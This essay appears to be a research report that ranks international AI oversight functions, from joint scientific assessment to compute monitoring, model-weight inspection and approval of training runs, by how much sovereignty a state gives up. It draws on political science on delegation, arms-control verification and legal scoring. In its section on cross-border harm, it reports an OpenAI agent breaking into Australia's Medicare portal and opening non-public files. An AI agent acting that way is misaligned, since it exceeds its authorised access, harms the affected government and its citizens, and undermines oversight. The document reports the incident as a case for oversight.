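# Ranking AI oversight functions by the sovereignty cost of delegating them internationally

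## What international oversight of AI could consist of

International oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) covers any arrangement under which people outside a state's government examine or help decide how that state's companies and agencies develop AI. As of December 2026, little of it is binding. The United Nations (UN) has a scientific panel and a global dialogue, governments hold summits, and some of the public bodies that test advanced models share findings. Proposals go much further, up to an agency that could forbid a company to train a new model. The most ambitious proposals concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

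A state that accepts such an arrangement gives something up, such as a decision it used to take alone or a secret it used to keep. That loss is the sovereignty cost, and it varies greatly from one oversight job to the next. Receiving a joint scientific report has almost no sovereignty cost, while letting foreign inspectors into a government's most secure data centre may have a high one. The unit of comparison is therefore the oversight function, meaning one distinct job in overseeing AI, considered apart from the body that does it.

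### From chips to release

Developers of frontier AI models need very large numbers of specialised chips. The field uses the word "compute" for these chips, the data centres that house them and the calculation they perform. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) found that a single company holds 80% or more of the world market at several steps in the supply chain: ASML in the machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC in making the most advanced chips, and Nvidia in designing chips for AI. Chips are also physical objects that need buildings and electricity, so an outside body could count them, register their owners or visit the sites.

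The developer then gathers and cleans the training data, an immense number of examples from across the internet. An outside body could ask what the data includes and whether anyone has filtered out dangerous knowledge. The next step is the training run, the computation that produces the model. An outside body could demand notice before the run starts, or withhold permission for it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, the main phase uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months, and building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. During the run, an algorithm keeps adjusting the strengths of the connections inside the network, which engineers call weights. After the run, the weights exist as files, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model.

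Developers then train the model further, using narrower examples and rewards. Recent gains have come increasingly from this stage, and from giving a finished model more compute while it works on a question. Some researchers have refined highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples generated by a stronger model. A body that monitored only very large training runs would miss some of this progress.

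Developers also test the model for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The United Nations panel noted that companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and that government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. An outside body could prescribe the tests, repeat them, or examine the model's internal workings. Some methods, such as a classifier that checks a model's internal activity for signs of dishonesty, require deeper access than customers get.

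At release, the company either keeps the weights and sells access over the internet, or publishes them for anyone to download. An outside body could delay either kind of release. A company that keeps the weights can still change or withdraw the model later, but nobody can recall weights once they are public. After release, oversight consists of watching for harm and passing on reports of it. Companies also run new models internally, sometimes without releasing them, and outsiders know especially little about this internal use.

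### Six functions

These steps give an outside body six possible jobs, listed here roughly from the least intrusive to the most.

In scientific assessment, experts from many countries collect evidence on what AI can do and what harm it may cause, and publish it for every government. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI now does this. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity, and under their mandate they may inform policy but not prescribe it.

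States can agree on evaluation methods (ways of testing a model) so that their results are comparable. For example, the British and Japanese AI safety institutes (government bodies that test advanced models) could agree on a single test of whether a model helps a novice make a pathogen, and each would run it in its own country.

Under incident notification, a state agrees to tell other states when an AI system has caused or nearly caused serious harm. If an American company's model disabled a hospital network in Brazil, the US government would have to inform the Brazilian government within a set time.

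Compute monitoring tracks where advanced AI chips are and how their owners use them. An international agency might keep a registry of these chips and send inspectors to check that a data centre holds what its owner declared. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) traces the registry idea to Balwit.

Access to models and weights lets outsiders examine the model itself as well as the building where it runs. Testers from an international body might query an unreleased model over a secure connection or, in the most intrusive form, examine its weights on the company's premises.

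If an outside body must approve training runs, it can veto them. The campaign group PauseAI has proposed an International AI Safety Agency with this power. Developers would need its approval to start any training run above a certain size and to deploy models.

### Why do it internationally

AI can cause harm outside the country where it was built. In June 2026 an AI agent (a system that plans and acts towards a goal with little supervision) from OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, broke into the Australian government's Medicare Statistics Portal. Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reports that it opened both public and non-public files. The Australian public learned of the breach in late September, and officials were furious that the company had taken months to disclose it, according to Kobie's *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (2026).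 The damage seems to have been small. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese did not believe at that stage that the agent had reached any personal information, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). But no domestic regulator can do much when the developer is in one country and the victim is the government of another.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) concludes that national regulation may fail to manage the risks of AI even inside the state that adopts it, because people use AI products across borders and accidents and misuse have effects across them too.

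Strict rules in one country also give companies a reason to go elsewhere. Maas and Villalobos review a proposal by Bremmer and Suleyman for a Geotechnology Stability Board, intended partly to stop technology firms from hiding behind their corporate domiciles. Moving a registered office is easier than moving a hundred thousand chips and their power supply, so the threat to leave is probably weaker for frontier training than for most software. The threat may still influence governments, since Ho and colleagues observed in 2023 that opponents of AI regulation were already appealing to national competitiveness.

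A shortage of expertise is another reason for international oversight. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess a frontier model, according to the United Nations panel, and 118 countries take no part in the major discussions on governing AI. Shared tests or reports would spare each of them from building its own laboratory. This is a good argument for the milder functions, but it does little to justify a veto over training runs, which has to be justified by the danger of cross-border harm.

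States can influence AI abroad without giving up any sovereignty by regulating at home or controlling chip exports and relying on the effects to spread. Maas and Villalobos list this as an approach to governing AI separate from building new institutions. It suits states with a huge market or control over a scarce input, but most states have neither.

### Who would be involved

The United States and China host most frontier AI development. In 2025, according to the United Nations panel, the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters and China had 15%. American institutions produced 59 notable models that year, Chinese institutions 35, and the rest of the world 13. Any oversight function that requires access to data centres or model weights will therefore take far more sovereignty from these two states than from any other, but an arrangement that left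 them out would oversee very little frontier development.

The other states mostly depend on models they cannot inspect. The panel warned that countries relying on foreign models and cloud services may lose practical control over standards and safeguards. An international body could give these states a say they lack today, so delegating oversight to it can increase their sovereignty.

Private companies produced 91% of the notable models of 2025, and they make the decisions about safeguards, access and release. This complicates any treaty, because a government that promises outsiders access to model weights usually does not hold them and would first have to compel a company to hand them over.

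The UN has the widest membership. In July 2026 it convened all 193 member states in Geneva for the first session of its Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) places that meeting in the same period of about six weeks as a summit of the G7, a group of rich democracies, where leaders gave frontier AI executives seats at their own table. The safety institutes have technical staff that most governments lack. The British one is now called the AI Security Institute, and the American one is called CAISI.

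### Why an "IAEA for AI" has no single price

Proposals usually combine several oversight functions. In spring 2023 three founders of OpenAI, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, called for an "IAEA for superintelligence efforts". The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. UN Secretary-General António Guterres soon supported the idea. Less than a year later, Klein and Patrick (2024), in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, judged that the search for a single institution had faded because the problems were too varied and the geopolitics too complicated for one body. They expected several overlapping institutions instead. The comparison with the IAEA has survived, however, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) treats IAEA safeguards as the most frequently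 cited model.

Researchers have usually sorted such proposals by type of institution. Ho and colleagues identify eight international functions and group them into four bodies:

- a Commission on Frontier AI, to build scientific consensus
- an Advanced AI Governance Organization, to set standards, help states apply them and possibly monitor compliance
- a Frontier AI Collaborative, to spread access to the technology
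- an AI Safety Project, for joint research.

Maas and Villalobos cover more, grouping 49 proposals under seven models: scientific consensus-building, political consensus-building, coordination of regulation, enforcement of standards or restrictions, emergency response, joint research, and distribution of benefits.

These groupings are useful for designing an organisation but too coarse for working out what a state gives up. The single heading of enforcement covers compute monitoring, inspection of AI systems and approval of training runs, though a government might well tolerate a chip registry and refuse the rest. The six functions exclude joint research and the distribution of benefits because these mainly offer states something and need not involve checking on anyone.

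The table takes five proposals from the review by Maas and Villalobos and matches each, approximately, to the six functions.

| Proposed body | Proposed by | What it would do | Functions involved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IAEA for superintelligence | Altman and others | Inspect systems, require audits, test against safety standards, restrict deployment | Evaluation methods, access to models, and a power of refusal close to approval of training runs |
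| Global AI Observatory | Mulgan and others | Publish a yearly report, keep an incident database and a registry of crucial AI systems | Scientific assessment, incident notification |
| International Artificial Intelligence Agency | Chesterman | Draw up safety standards, trace those responsible for "rogue" AI, give early notice of emergencies | Incident notification, perhaps evaluation methods |
| International Agency for Artificial Intelligence | Guest | Verify compliance through mechanisms on chips and on-site inspections | Compute monitoring |
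| International AI Safety Agency | PauseAI | Approve deployments, and training runs above a certain size | Approval of training runs |

Proposals for international AI bodies can share a name but differ in function. Chesterman's agency and Guest's share the initials IAIA but would do quite different work. Erdélyi and Goldsmith's International AI Organisation would be a forum for discussion and non-binding standards, while Trager and colleagues' organisation of the same name would certify whole jurisdictions, with trade barriers against those that fail. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, found similar inconsistency across 43 works that draw on nuclear history. These works variously use the IAEA as a model for safety standards, technical research, safeguards and cooperation, and many of them reject copying any one institution.

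Proposals for an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) draw on a nuclear regime with several separate parts. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) distinguishes the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which contains the states' commitments, from the IAEA, which verifies them. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* notes that domestic nuclear regulation and the physical protection of material stay in national hands. The IAEA also acquired its powers slowly. It opened in 1957, adopted its first safeguards document in 1961, took a leading part in non-proliferation with the treaty of 1968, and gained stronger verification powers only in 1997. An "IAEA for AI" modelled on the agency as it was in 1957 would require much less of states than one modelled on the agency as it was in 1997.

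A government that turns down the agency Altman and his colleagues described might object to inspectors handling its companies' models but accept common tests, which it might already be developing with allies. A ranking that scored the whole package would count the refusal against both. More recent packages present the same problem. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes one multilateral body to negotiate safety standards, certify compliance through devices on the chips, and audit when someone contests the result. It addresses worries about sovereignty by having the chips do the checking locally and keep private data private. That may well reassure a state about certification, but not about audits, which would still bring in outsiders.

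Packages of oversight functions are easier to assess once the sovereignty cost of each function is known, even if there are good reasons to delegate the functions together. Ho and colleagues grouped their functions because they saw synergies between them, and some functions are of little use alone. A veto over training runs, for example, cannot be enforced if nobody can detect a run that went ahead without permission. Packaging can also help win agreement. States accepted nuclear safeguards in exchange for access to civilian nuclear technology, and they might not have accepted the safeguards by themselves. But to work out how much benefit-sharing would persuade a state to accept inspections, a negotiator first has to know how much sovereignty the state would give up by accepting them.

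How much sovereignty a state gives up by delegating a single function depends on how the function is designed. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, contrasts two designs. In the first, an international agency would monitor firms and computing clusters, possibly with its own inspectors. In the second, proposed by Trager and colleagues, an international organisation would certify jurisdictions and leave the companies to national regulators. Belfield regards the difference as a spectrum, but it could still determine whether a state worried about industrial secrets agrees to oversight, since under the second design its own officials would monitor the companies.

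Which of the six functions have states accepted so far, and what separates those from the ones they have refused?

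## What sovereignty cost means

The idea of sovereignty cost comes from political science. Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal set it out in a 2000 article on why states choose binding or non-binding agreements. In a passage quoted in Hathaway's *International Delegation and State Sovereignty* (2008), they describe costs ranging from a different outcome on one issue, to lost authority over a whole area of decisions, to "more fundamental encroachments on state sovereignty".

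The mildest sovereignty cost is an unwelcome outcome on one issue. A government might adopt a shared safety test and find that a domestic model fails it. The cost is greater if an international body sets the safety limits for all frontier models and national regulators merely apply them, because the government has lost authority over the whole area. Abbott and Snidal considered the cost highest when an arrangement interferes with a state's relationship to its citizens or territory. Foreign inspectors with a right to enter a data centre would do that, and so would an agency that could forbid a company from training a model its own country's law allows.

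Sovereignty costs depend on the subject as well as the kind of interference. Abbott and Snidal expected especially high costs in national security. Rivals fear that an agreement will carry risks they failed to foresee, or that the other side will gain more from it. Even allies with a common enemy dislike giving up control over their own defence. Costs are usually low on technical matters where states want much the same thing. Frontier AI raises both kinds of issue, since a common format for test results is a technical matter and a model that can break into foreign networks is a military one.

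Hathaway finds this range too broad, because any agreement that changes a state's behaviour would then have a sovereignty cost. She prefers to count only reductions in autonomy, so an agreement that gives no authority to an international body would have little or no sovereignty cost. Her definition works well for courts and regulators but less well for AI. Two governments could promise to show each other their companies' model weights without creating an international body, and both would think they had given something up. The broader range is more useful here, as long as a change in outcome alone is given little weight.

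### Which kind of sovereignty

"Sovereignty" has several meanings, and a state can have one kind without another. Krasner (2001), in *Rethinking the sovereign state model*, separates four:

- Interdependence sovereignty is a state's ability to control what crosses its borders.
- Domestic sovereignty is the structure of authority inside a state and its ability to regulate behaviour there.
- Vattelian sovereignty, named after the eighteenth-century jurist Emmerich de Vattel, is the exclusion of outside authority from a state's affairs.
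- International legal sovereignty is recognition by other states, which brings the capacity to make treaties.

During the Cold War, for example, eastern European states had international legal sovereignty but little Vattelian sovereignty, because the Soviet Union controlled much of their domestic politics. Krasner was not writing about AI, but his categories fit the six oversight functions roughly as follows.

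| Oversight function | Sovereignty most affected | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scientific assessment | Domestic | Governments receive evidence that helps them regulate, and need not act on it |
| Evaluation methods | Domestic | Regulators use tests that they did not design alone |
| Incident notification | Interdependence | States get warning of harm from abroad but can no longer keep their own incidents quiet |
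| Compute monitoring | Interdependence and Vattelian | A registry helps states track chips across borders, while inspections bring in outside authority |
| Access to models and weights | Vattelian | Outsiders may examine what a state would otherwise let its companies keep private |
| Approval of training runs | Vattelian | An outside body can forbid what national law allows |

International legal sovereignty is missing from the table because a state uses it to join any of these arrangements and keeps it afterwards. The heavy losses are mostly to Vattelian sovereignty, while interdependence sovereignty and domestic sovereignty often increase. For example, when an OpenAI agent broke into Australia's Medicare portal, Australia failed to control something that crossed its border. A duty on the United States to report such incidents would have given Australia back some of that control.

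### What sovereignty cost is not

A government can object to oversight in the name of sovereignty when it is really worried about something else.

A state can lose secrets without losing sovereignty. If hackers steal a model's weights from a company in California, the United States loses a valuable secret, but it has accepted no international arrangement and keeps its legal authority. A treaty that obliges it to admit inspectors has a sovereignty cost even if they learn nothing new, because the government can no longer decide who comes in. Both losses can occur when an agreement makes a state reveal something. The sovereignty cost is the state's loss of control over who knows the information, and any harm a rival does with it is an additional loss.

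A country can also lose its competitive lead without losing sovereignty. If an American company publishes its best model and Chinese developers build on it, the American lead shrinks, but the US government keeps the same powers. Conversely, an agency that halted large training runs worldwide could take a major decision away from every government without changing which country leads.

Financial cost is easier to separate from sovereignty cost. A state that pays a share of the running costs of an international chip registry gives up money but no authority. Inspections are also usually cheap, at least compared with an arms race.

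Distrust of a particular body is easily confused with sovereignty cost, because either can lead a government to refuse the same request. China might refuse model testers from an organisation run mainly by Americans but accept the same tests from one it had helped set up. A rough check is to imagine the body the government trusts most doing the job. Any objection that remains is probably about sovereignty.

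States may also avoid monitoring for reasons unrelated to sovereignty. Guzman (2003), in *The Design of International Agreements*, compares treaties with contracts. A company that breaks a contract usually pays damages, so the other party gains what the company loses. A state that breaks a treaty mostly loses reputation, which nobody gains. Monitoring increases this joint loss by making violations more visible, so states have a reason to leave it out even if they do not mind inspectors. Guzman offers this as a complement to other explanations, including domestic politics. If he is right, a state's refusal of monitoring is weak evidence of a high sovereignty cost unless its reasons are known.

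### Why inspection can be dangerous

Some states refuse inspections that could prove they are not cheating, because they fear what a rival would do with the results. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this fear explains much of the world's military spending, though states often blame the failure of arms control on the risk of cheating.

The model has two states, A and B. B might arm, and A might respond with something costly, such as an attack, sanctions or new weapons of its own.

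1. Without a deal, B arms, because a stronger B can demand better terms. A either responds or tolerates it, and resources go to waste in both cases.
2. A deal can avoid the waste. B agrees not to arm, and A offers B better terms in return.
3. B will keep its promise only if cheating does not pay, so A needs a good enough chance of catching it. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency requirement.
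4. If A's spies and satellites already give it that chance, the two can make a deal without inspections.
5. Otherwise B has to open itself to monitoring. If monitoring revealed only whether B was arming, some deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat.
6. But inspectors also learn other things, such as the weak points of a military base. Past a certain level of openness, A would do better to exploit this knowledge than to keep the deal. B therefore has a maximum level of openness, which is the security requirement.
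7. A deal with inspections is possible only if the minimum that A needs is no higher than the maximum that B can safely allow.

In the case without inspections, the condition in step 3 is

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here τ is the chance that A detects an attempt to arm, λ is the chance that the attempt succeeds in a given period, and k is the cost of the attempt. G is how much better off B would be with the new weapons than if A caught and punished it. S is the most that A can offer B for complying, and δ discounts future gains. The left side is B's expected loss from cheating, and the right side is its expected gain. Better detection raises only the left side. The condition for a deal with inspections has the same form, but there a higher τ also improves A's prospects in a conflict.

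Suppose A needs a 70% chance of catching B, but B can safely allow only enough access to give A a 50% chance. They will not reach a deal, even though both would prefer one to an arms race.

The conflict between the two requirements is worst when the forbidden activity is small, easy to disguise as civilian work, and located beside other secrets. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing fissile material, the fuel for nuclear weapons, with a ban on turning it into bombs. Production needs a few large plants that work slowly. Bomb-making is quick, and inspectors might have to search many military bases to rule it out. Compute monitoring looks more like the ban on production, since frontier data centres are large and few. Checking what a model can do, or what someone has done with its weights, looks more like the search for bomb-making. The comparison is imperfect because a data centre that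 trains a commercial model can also run military work, and the same chips may do both on the same day. Vaynman and Volpe observe in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses to some degree. Technical methods that limit what inspectors learn would reduce the conflict.

Iraq, one of Coe and Vaynman's cases, had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed that the United States would use the findings to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured the outside world, and that failure contributed to the war of 2003. The inspectors worked for the United Nations, so giving the job to an international body does not by itself remove the fear that a rival will get the results.

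The other cases are the great powers between the world wars and the superpowers in the Cold War. Together, the three cases account for almost 40% of all global arming in the past two centuries. This is good evidence that the problem is common in arms control, though how strongly it applies to AI depends on how much military work shares a site with commercial models. The model also assumes that both states would want a deal if they could verify it. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that adversaries must first be open to an agreement in principle, and no verification method can create that openness.

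### Whether delegation is a loss at all

Some scholars object that "sovereignty cost" misdescribes what happens when a state delegates. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Sovereignty includes the power to make binding agreements, so a state that makes one is using its sovereignty.
2. An international body has authority over a state only because the state consented, and the state can nearly always take that authority back.
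3. A state has little control over harm that begins abroad, however complete its authority at home.
4. States that pool their authority gain a say over one another's conduct that none of them had alone.
5. Delegation is therefore an exercise of sovereignty, and it can leave a state with more control than before.

Hathaway gives the fullest defence of the first two premises. She argues that members of the World Trade Organization have not meaningfully lost sovereignty, because they can leave. Krasner agrees that a state can give up Vattelian sovereignty by using its international legal sovereignty, as the members of the European Union did when they created a common court.

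Guzman gives an example that supports the third premise. Suppose 30% of the acid rain from Canadian pollution falls on the United States. Canada pays the full price of cleaner industry but gets only 70% of the benefit, so it regulates too little. The United States has the same incentive, and each country ends up with pollution it cannot stop alone. AI safety testing may work similarly, since the developer's country pays for it and many of the people the testing protects live elsewhere.

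For the fourth premise, Bradley and Kelley (2008) note in *The Concept of International Delegation* that states sometimes delegate authority that did not exist before they created it. For example, an international court can settle a dispute between two countries, which neither could do by itself. On this view, an agency that inspected data centres in both the United States and China would give each government a power over the other's companies that it now lacks.

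Delegation can have a sovereignty cost even if all four premises are true. Someone who takes a good job has chosen freely and may be much better off, but she can no longer do as she likes during working hours. Similarly, if the United States and China both admitted inspectors, each might gain more from seeing the other's data centres than it lost by opening its own, but it would still have lost the right to keep its own closed. It therefore makes sense to rank functions by what states give up, before subtracting what they gain.

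The premise about consent is also weaker than it looks. Hathaway concedes that the people who consent may not be the ones who normally make the law. In the United States, for example, the Senate approves treaties and the House of Representatives has no vote. A state's treaties also generally survive changes of government, even when the state adopts an entirely new constitution. By her count, 187 states adopted 261 such constitutions between 1960 and the late 2000s. Leaving a treaty can damage a state's reputation, and the UN Charter has no exit clause. Pavel (2025), in *The ethics of state consent to international law*, raises broader doubts about whether consent has the value its defenders claim.

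A state that leaves an inspection treaty can keep inspectors out, but it can't make them forget what they saw. AI adds the risk that someone will copy a model's weights, which withdrawal can't undo. The power to withdraw therefore protects a state much better against a body that makes rules than against one that has access to secrets.

### An inspection the state could refuse

Suppose Japan invites testers from an international body to spend two days at a data centre near Tokyo, though no treaty obliges it to admit anyone to its data centres. Foreigners enter a sensitive site, but Japan loses no authority because it chose the visitors and can send them home at any time. The visit has no sovereignty cost on Hathaway's narrower definition, but it has a small one on the broader definition because Japan no longer controls everything the testers have learned.

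Now suppose Japan has ratified a treaty letting the same testers come at two days' notice. They visit the same building and write the same notes. The sovereignty cost is considerably higher, because Japan cannot turn them away without violating the treaty, and it has accepted the same limit on future visits.

A right to refuse may also mean little in practice. Krasner distinguishes contracts, which governments enter because they expect to gain, from coercion, in which a stronger state uses threats to leave a weaker one worse off. If a supplier country offers Japan extra chips in return for the visit, Japan can decline and be no worse off. If the supplier threatens to cut off the chips Japan already buys, Japan may still lawfully refuse, but its choice is much less free.

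The voluntary visit and the treaty inspection expose the same secrets and differ only in who decides on access. A measure based only on legal commitments would capture that difference but assign the voluntary visit a sovereignty cost of zero. Measuring sovereignty cost therefore also requires recording how far outsiders can see into a state's facilities, data and models.

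## Measuring sovereignty cost by obligation, precision and delegation

Political scientists and lawyers already have a way of comparing international commitments by their legal form. Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, break a commitment down into three dimensions:

- Obligation is how far the commitment is legally binding.
- Precision is how exactly a rule specifies what a state must do, and so how little room it leaves for the state's own reading.
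- Delegation is how much authority a third party has to interpret the rule, monitor compliance, decide disputes or enforce.

Each dimension is a matter of degree, and negotiators can raise one without raising the others.

### Degrees of commitment

The strongest obligation is an unconditional duty. Under the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, for example, an embassy's archives are inviolable "at any time and wherever they may be". The weakest is a text whose signatories expressly deny any intent to create legal duties, such as the forest principles that governments agreed in 1992. Drafters can create obligations between these extremes in many ways. Members of the International Monetary Fund need only "endeavor" to adopt certain economic policies. Parties to the UN climate convention must limit their emissions, but only after considering their own national priorities. Most arms control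 treaties let a state leave if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, and the state alone decides whether they have.

Rules vary in precision, from those that leave little room for interpretation to those so vague that nobody can tell whether a state is complying. A speed limit of 50 miles per hour is more precise than a ban on reckless driving. Vague standards work well enough in domestic law because courts settle what they mean. Most international agreements have no such court, so states usually interpret vague rules for themselves. The labour agreement attached to the North American Free Trade Agreement, for instance, required its members to "provide for high labor standards".

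Abbott and colleagues grade delegation on two scales. The scale for disputes rises from plain bargaining through mediation and non-binding arbitration to courts that issue binding judgments. The scale for making and applying rules rises from a forum where governments negotiate, through recommendations and monitoring, to a body that issues and enforces binding regulations.

In a common shorthand, [O,P,D], a capital letter marks a high level of obligation, precision or delegation, a small letter marks a moderate level and a dash marks a low one. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property is [O,P,D]. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water is [O,P,-] because it is binding and quite precise but delegates almost no authority. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a Cold War accord on security and cooperation in Europe, is [-,p,-].

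### Kinds of delegated authority

Delegation (D) can cover very different jobs. Bradley and Kelley distinguish the types of authority that states delegate, including research and advice, monitoring, regulation and adjudication, and warn that ignoring the differences may lead to misleading generalisations. The UN's scientific panel on AI carries out research and gives advice. An inspectorate that counted chips would monitor, an agency that set limits on training runs would regulate, and a tribunal that ruled on whether a state had broken those limits would adjudicate.

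Bradley and Kelley add that the extent of a delegation also depends on the legal effect of the body's actions and on its independence. A committee of government delegates can do little that its governments oppose. If the same committee had its own staff and a chair whom no government could dismiss, the states would have given up more sovereignty, even if the committee's mandate were the same.

*When, What, and Why do States Choose to Delegate?* (Koremenos 2008) examines a large set of agreements from the UN's treaty series and finds that almost half delegate something, most often the settlement of disputes. But *The Myth of International Delegation* (Guzman and Landsidle 2008) argues that meaningful delegations of sovereignty are extremely rare, and that states limit them carefully when they do make them. Both can be right if most delegations transfer little authority. A measure that recorded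 only whether a treaty delegates anything would not distinguish an advisory panel from a court.

### A binding treaty and a voluntary code

The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature, is the first legally binding international treaty on AI. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation separate from the European Union (EU), and countries outside Europe can join the treaty. Parties must keep the development and use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. In the shorthand, the treaty is roughly [O,-,-], the class in which Abbott and colleagues put the 1985 ozone convention.

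The treaty's obligations are real but have large gaps. A state need not apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security, and the treaty does not cover national defence. It also exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This exemption probably covers most frontier training runs and much testing before release.

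The treaty's wording is loose. Parties must ensure "adequate" transparency and oversight, for example, and promote reliability "as appropriate". According to the explanatory report that the Council of Europe (2024) published with the treaty, the drafters deliberately kept the principles general so that states could apply them flexibly. Governments can deal with private companies partly through voluntary measures, and they can also rely on laws they already have. The EU has declared that it will apply the treaty to companies through its AI Act.

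Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, traces how the convention's text became looser during negotiations. Early drafts covered private companies directly and gave people specific rights, such as a right to human review. Both were gone by the July 2023 draft. She argues that abstract wording does not necessarily weaken the obligations, which she interprets in light of human rights law. This argument is reasonable for a human rights treaty, where decades of case law can fill the gaps, but a treaty on training runs or model weights would have no comparable case law.

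The treaty delegates very little. Its Conference of the Parties consists of government representatives, who can recommend how to interpret the text and help settle disputes amicably. Each party sets up a domestic body to oversee compliance, and no international court or inspectorate has a role.

The treaty is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, and takes effect at least three months after the fifth. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, 20 states and the EU had signed it by late October 2026, but no state had ratified it. The signatories include the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, but not China.

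By contrast, the Hiroshima Process code of conduct, which the G7 adopted in October 2023 for organisations developing advanced AI, is voluntary and general. It gives no outside body authority over a developer or a state, so its shorthand is [-,-,-].

### A binding report and a voluntary test

Two invented arrangements show what a purely legal measure misses. The scores are illustrative and come from no published index.

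Obligation, precision and delegation each get a score from 0 (lowest) to 3 (highest). In one arrangement, a treaty obliges each member to publish a national report on AI every year. The treaty describes the contents loosely, and no outside body reviews the report. In the other, a government agrees to let a foreign AI safety institute test a domestic company's unreleased model. The agreement is voluntary and describes the tests loosely. The institute passes on its findings but makes no decisions.

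| | Binding duty to publish a report | Voluntary test of an unreleased model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Obligation | 3 | 0 |
| Precision | 1 | 1 |
| Delegation | 0 | 1 |
| **Legal total** | **4** | **2** |
| Access depth | 0 | 2 |
| **Total with access depth counted double** | **4** | **6** |

Most governments would probably find the report easier to accept than the test, even though the report appears to take away more sovereignty when judged by legal form alone. A government writes its own report and can leave out whatever it likes. Foreign testers gather their own information, which may include abilities and weaknesses that neither the company nor its government knew about, and they take that knowledge home.

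The legal measure gets this wrong because Abbott and colleagues designed it to assess how law-like a commitment is, so they deliberately left out the commitment's content and how demanding it is. They point out that an explicitly non-binding declaration can have exactly the same content as a treaty. But when a government objects to a commitment's sovereignty cost, it is often objecting to the content.

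The error is also likely to recur, because states choose the legal form with the content in mind. Abbott and colleagues observe that negotiators often choose softer arrangements when states are especially worried about their autonomy. A government that would never accept a binding duty to open its companies' models may agree to a voluntary test because it can stop at any time. A purely legal measure will therefore give low scores to some of the most sensitive arrangements.

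Access depth, meaning how far outsiders can see into a state's or company's facilities, data and models, corrects for this. The report scores 0 on this measure because outsiders see only what the government publishes. The test scores 2 because outsiders examine the model themselves, though without seeing its weights. Counting access depth double leaves the report's total at 4 and raises the test's to 6.

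Access counts double because outsiders keep what they have learned even after a state withdraws from an arrangement, and because fear of what a rival will learn can block a deal both sides want, as in Coe and Vaynman's model.

### Objections to the scores

A 3 for obligation is a higher level than a 1, but it is not three times as much, and one step up in obligation does not necessarily have the same sovereignty cost as one step up in delegation. Strictly speaking, the scores should therefore not be added. Abbott and colleagues were cautious even about ranking. They asked readers to treat their table of combinations as indicative and "not as a strict ordering", and thought precision in particular could be graded only roughly. They also mention an earlier researcher, John King Gamble, who rated treaties on a four-point scale of "concreteness" without describing what the points meant.

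The best remedy is to define each point on the scale and show the separate scores beside the total. Some arrangements can then be ranked without adding their scores. If one arrangement scores at least as high as another on every dimension and higher on at least one, it has the higher sovereignty cost under any positive weights. The report and the test cannot be ranked this way, because the report scores higher on obligation but lower on delegation and access.

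Their order therefore depends on the weights, which are a matter of judgement. If access depth has weight w, the test scores 2 + 2w and the report scores 4, so they tie when w = 1 and the test scores higher when w is greater. The three legal dimensions could also have different weights. Abbott and colleagues gave most importance to obligation, then delegation, then precision. If those dimensions have weights of 3, 2 and 1 respectively, the report scores 10 and the test scores 3 + 2w, so the test scores higher only when w is above 3.5.

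Someone who thinks sovereignty is mainly about legal authority could reasonably prefer those weights and give the report a higher sovereignty cost. The case for the double weight depends on what governments seem to fear, and better evidence about those fears could change it. In the meantime, any ranking is worth recalculating with access counted once and three times, because the result is weak if the order changes between those weights.

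More precise wording does not always raise a state's sovereignty cost. When a vague rule comes with a strong international body, the vagueness gives the body more power. At the 1998 conference that created the International Criminal Court, the United States wanted exact definitions of every crime in order to limit what it was delegating to the court. The same could happen in AI. Suppose one agency may forbid any training run it considers unacceptably dangerous, while another may forbid only runs above a stated amount of compute. The second agency scores higher for precision, but most governments would probably fear the first more. An arrangement with strong delegation may therefore have a high sovereignty cost despite a low score for precision.

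### Whether soft commitments are really soft

Another objection is that a score of 0 for obligation is misleading, because voluntary commitments can constrain states in practice. *International Soft Law* (Guzman and Meyer 2010) gives the example of SALT II, a treaty limiting nuclear weapons that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979. President Carter gave up on ratification after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and in 1982 the Reagan administration told the Soviet Union that it would not ratify the treaty either. Although neither side treated the treaty as binding law, both kept to its limits on the world's two largest nuclear arsenals for several years, each on condition that the other did.

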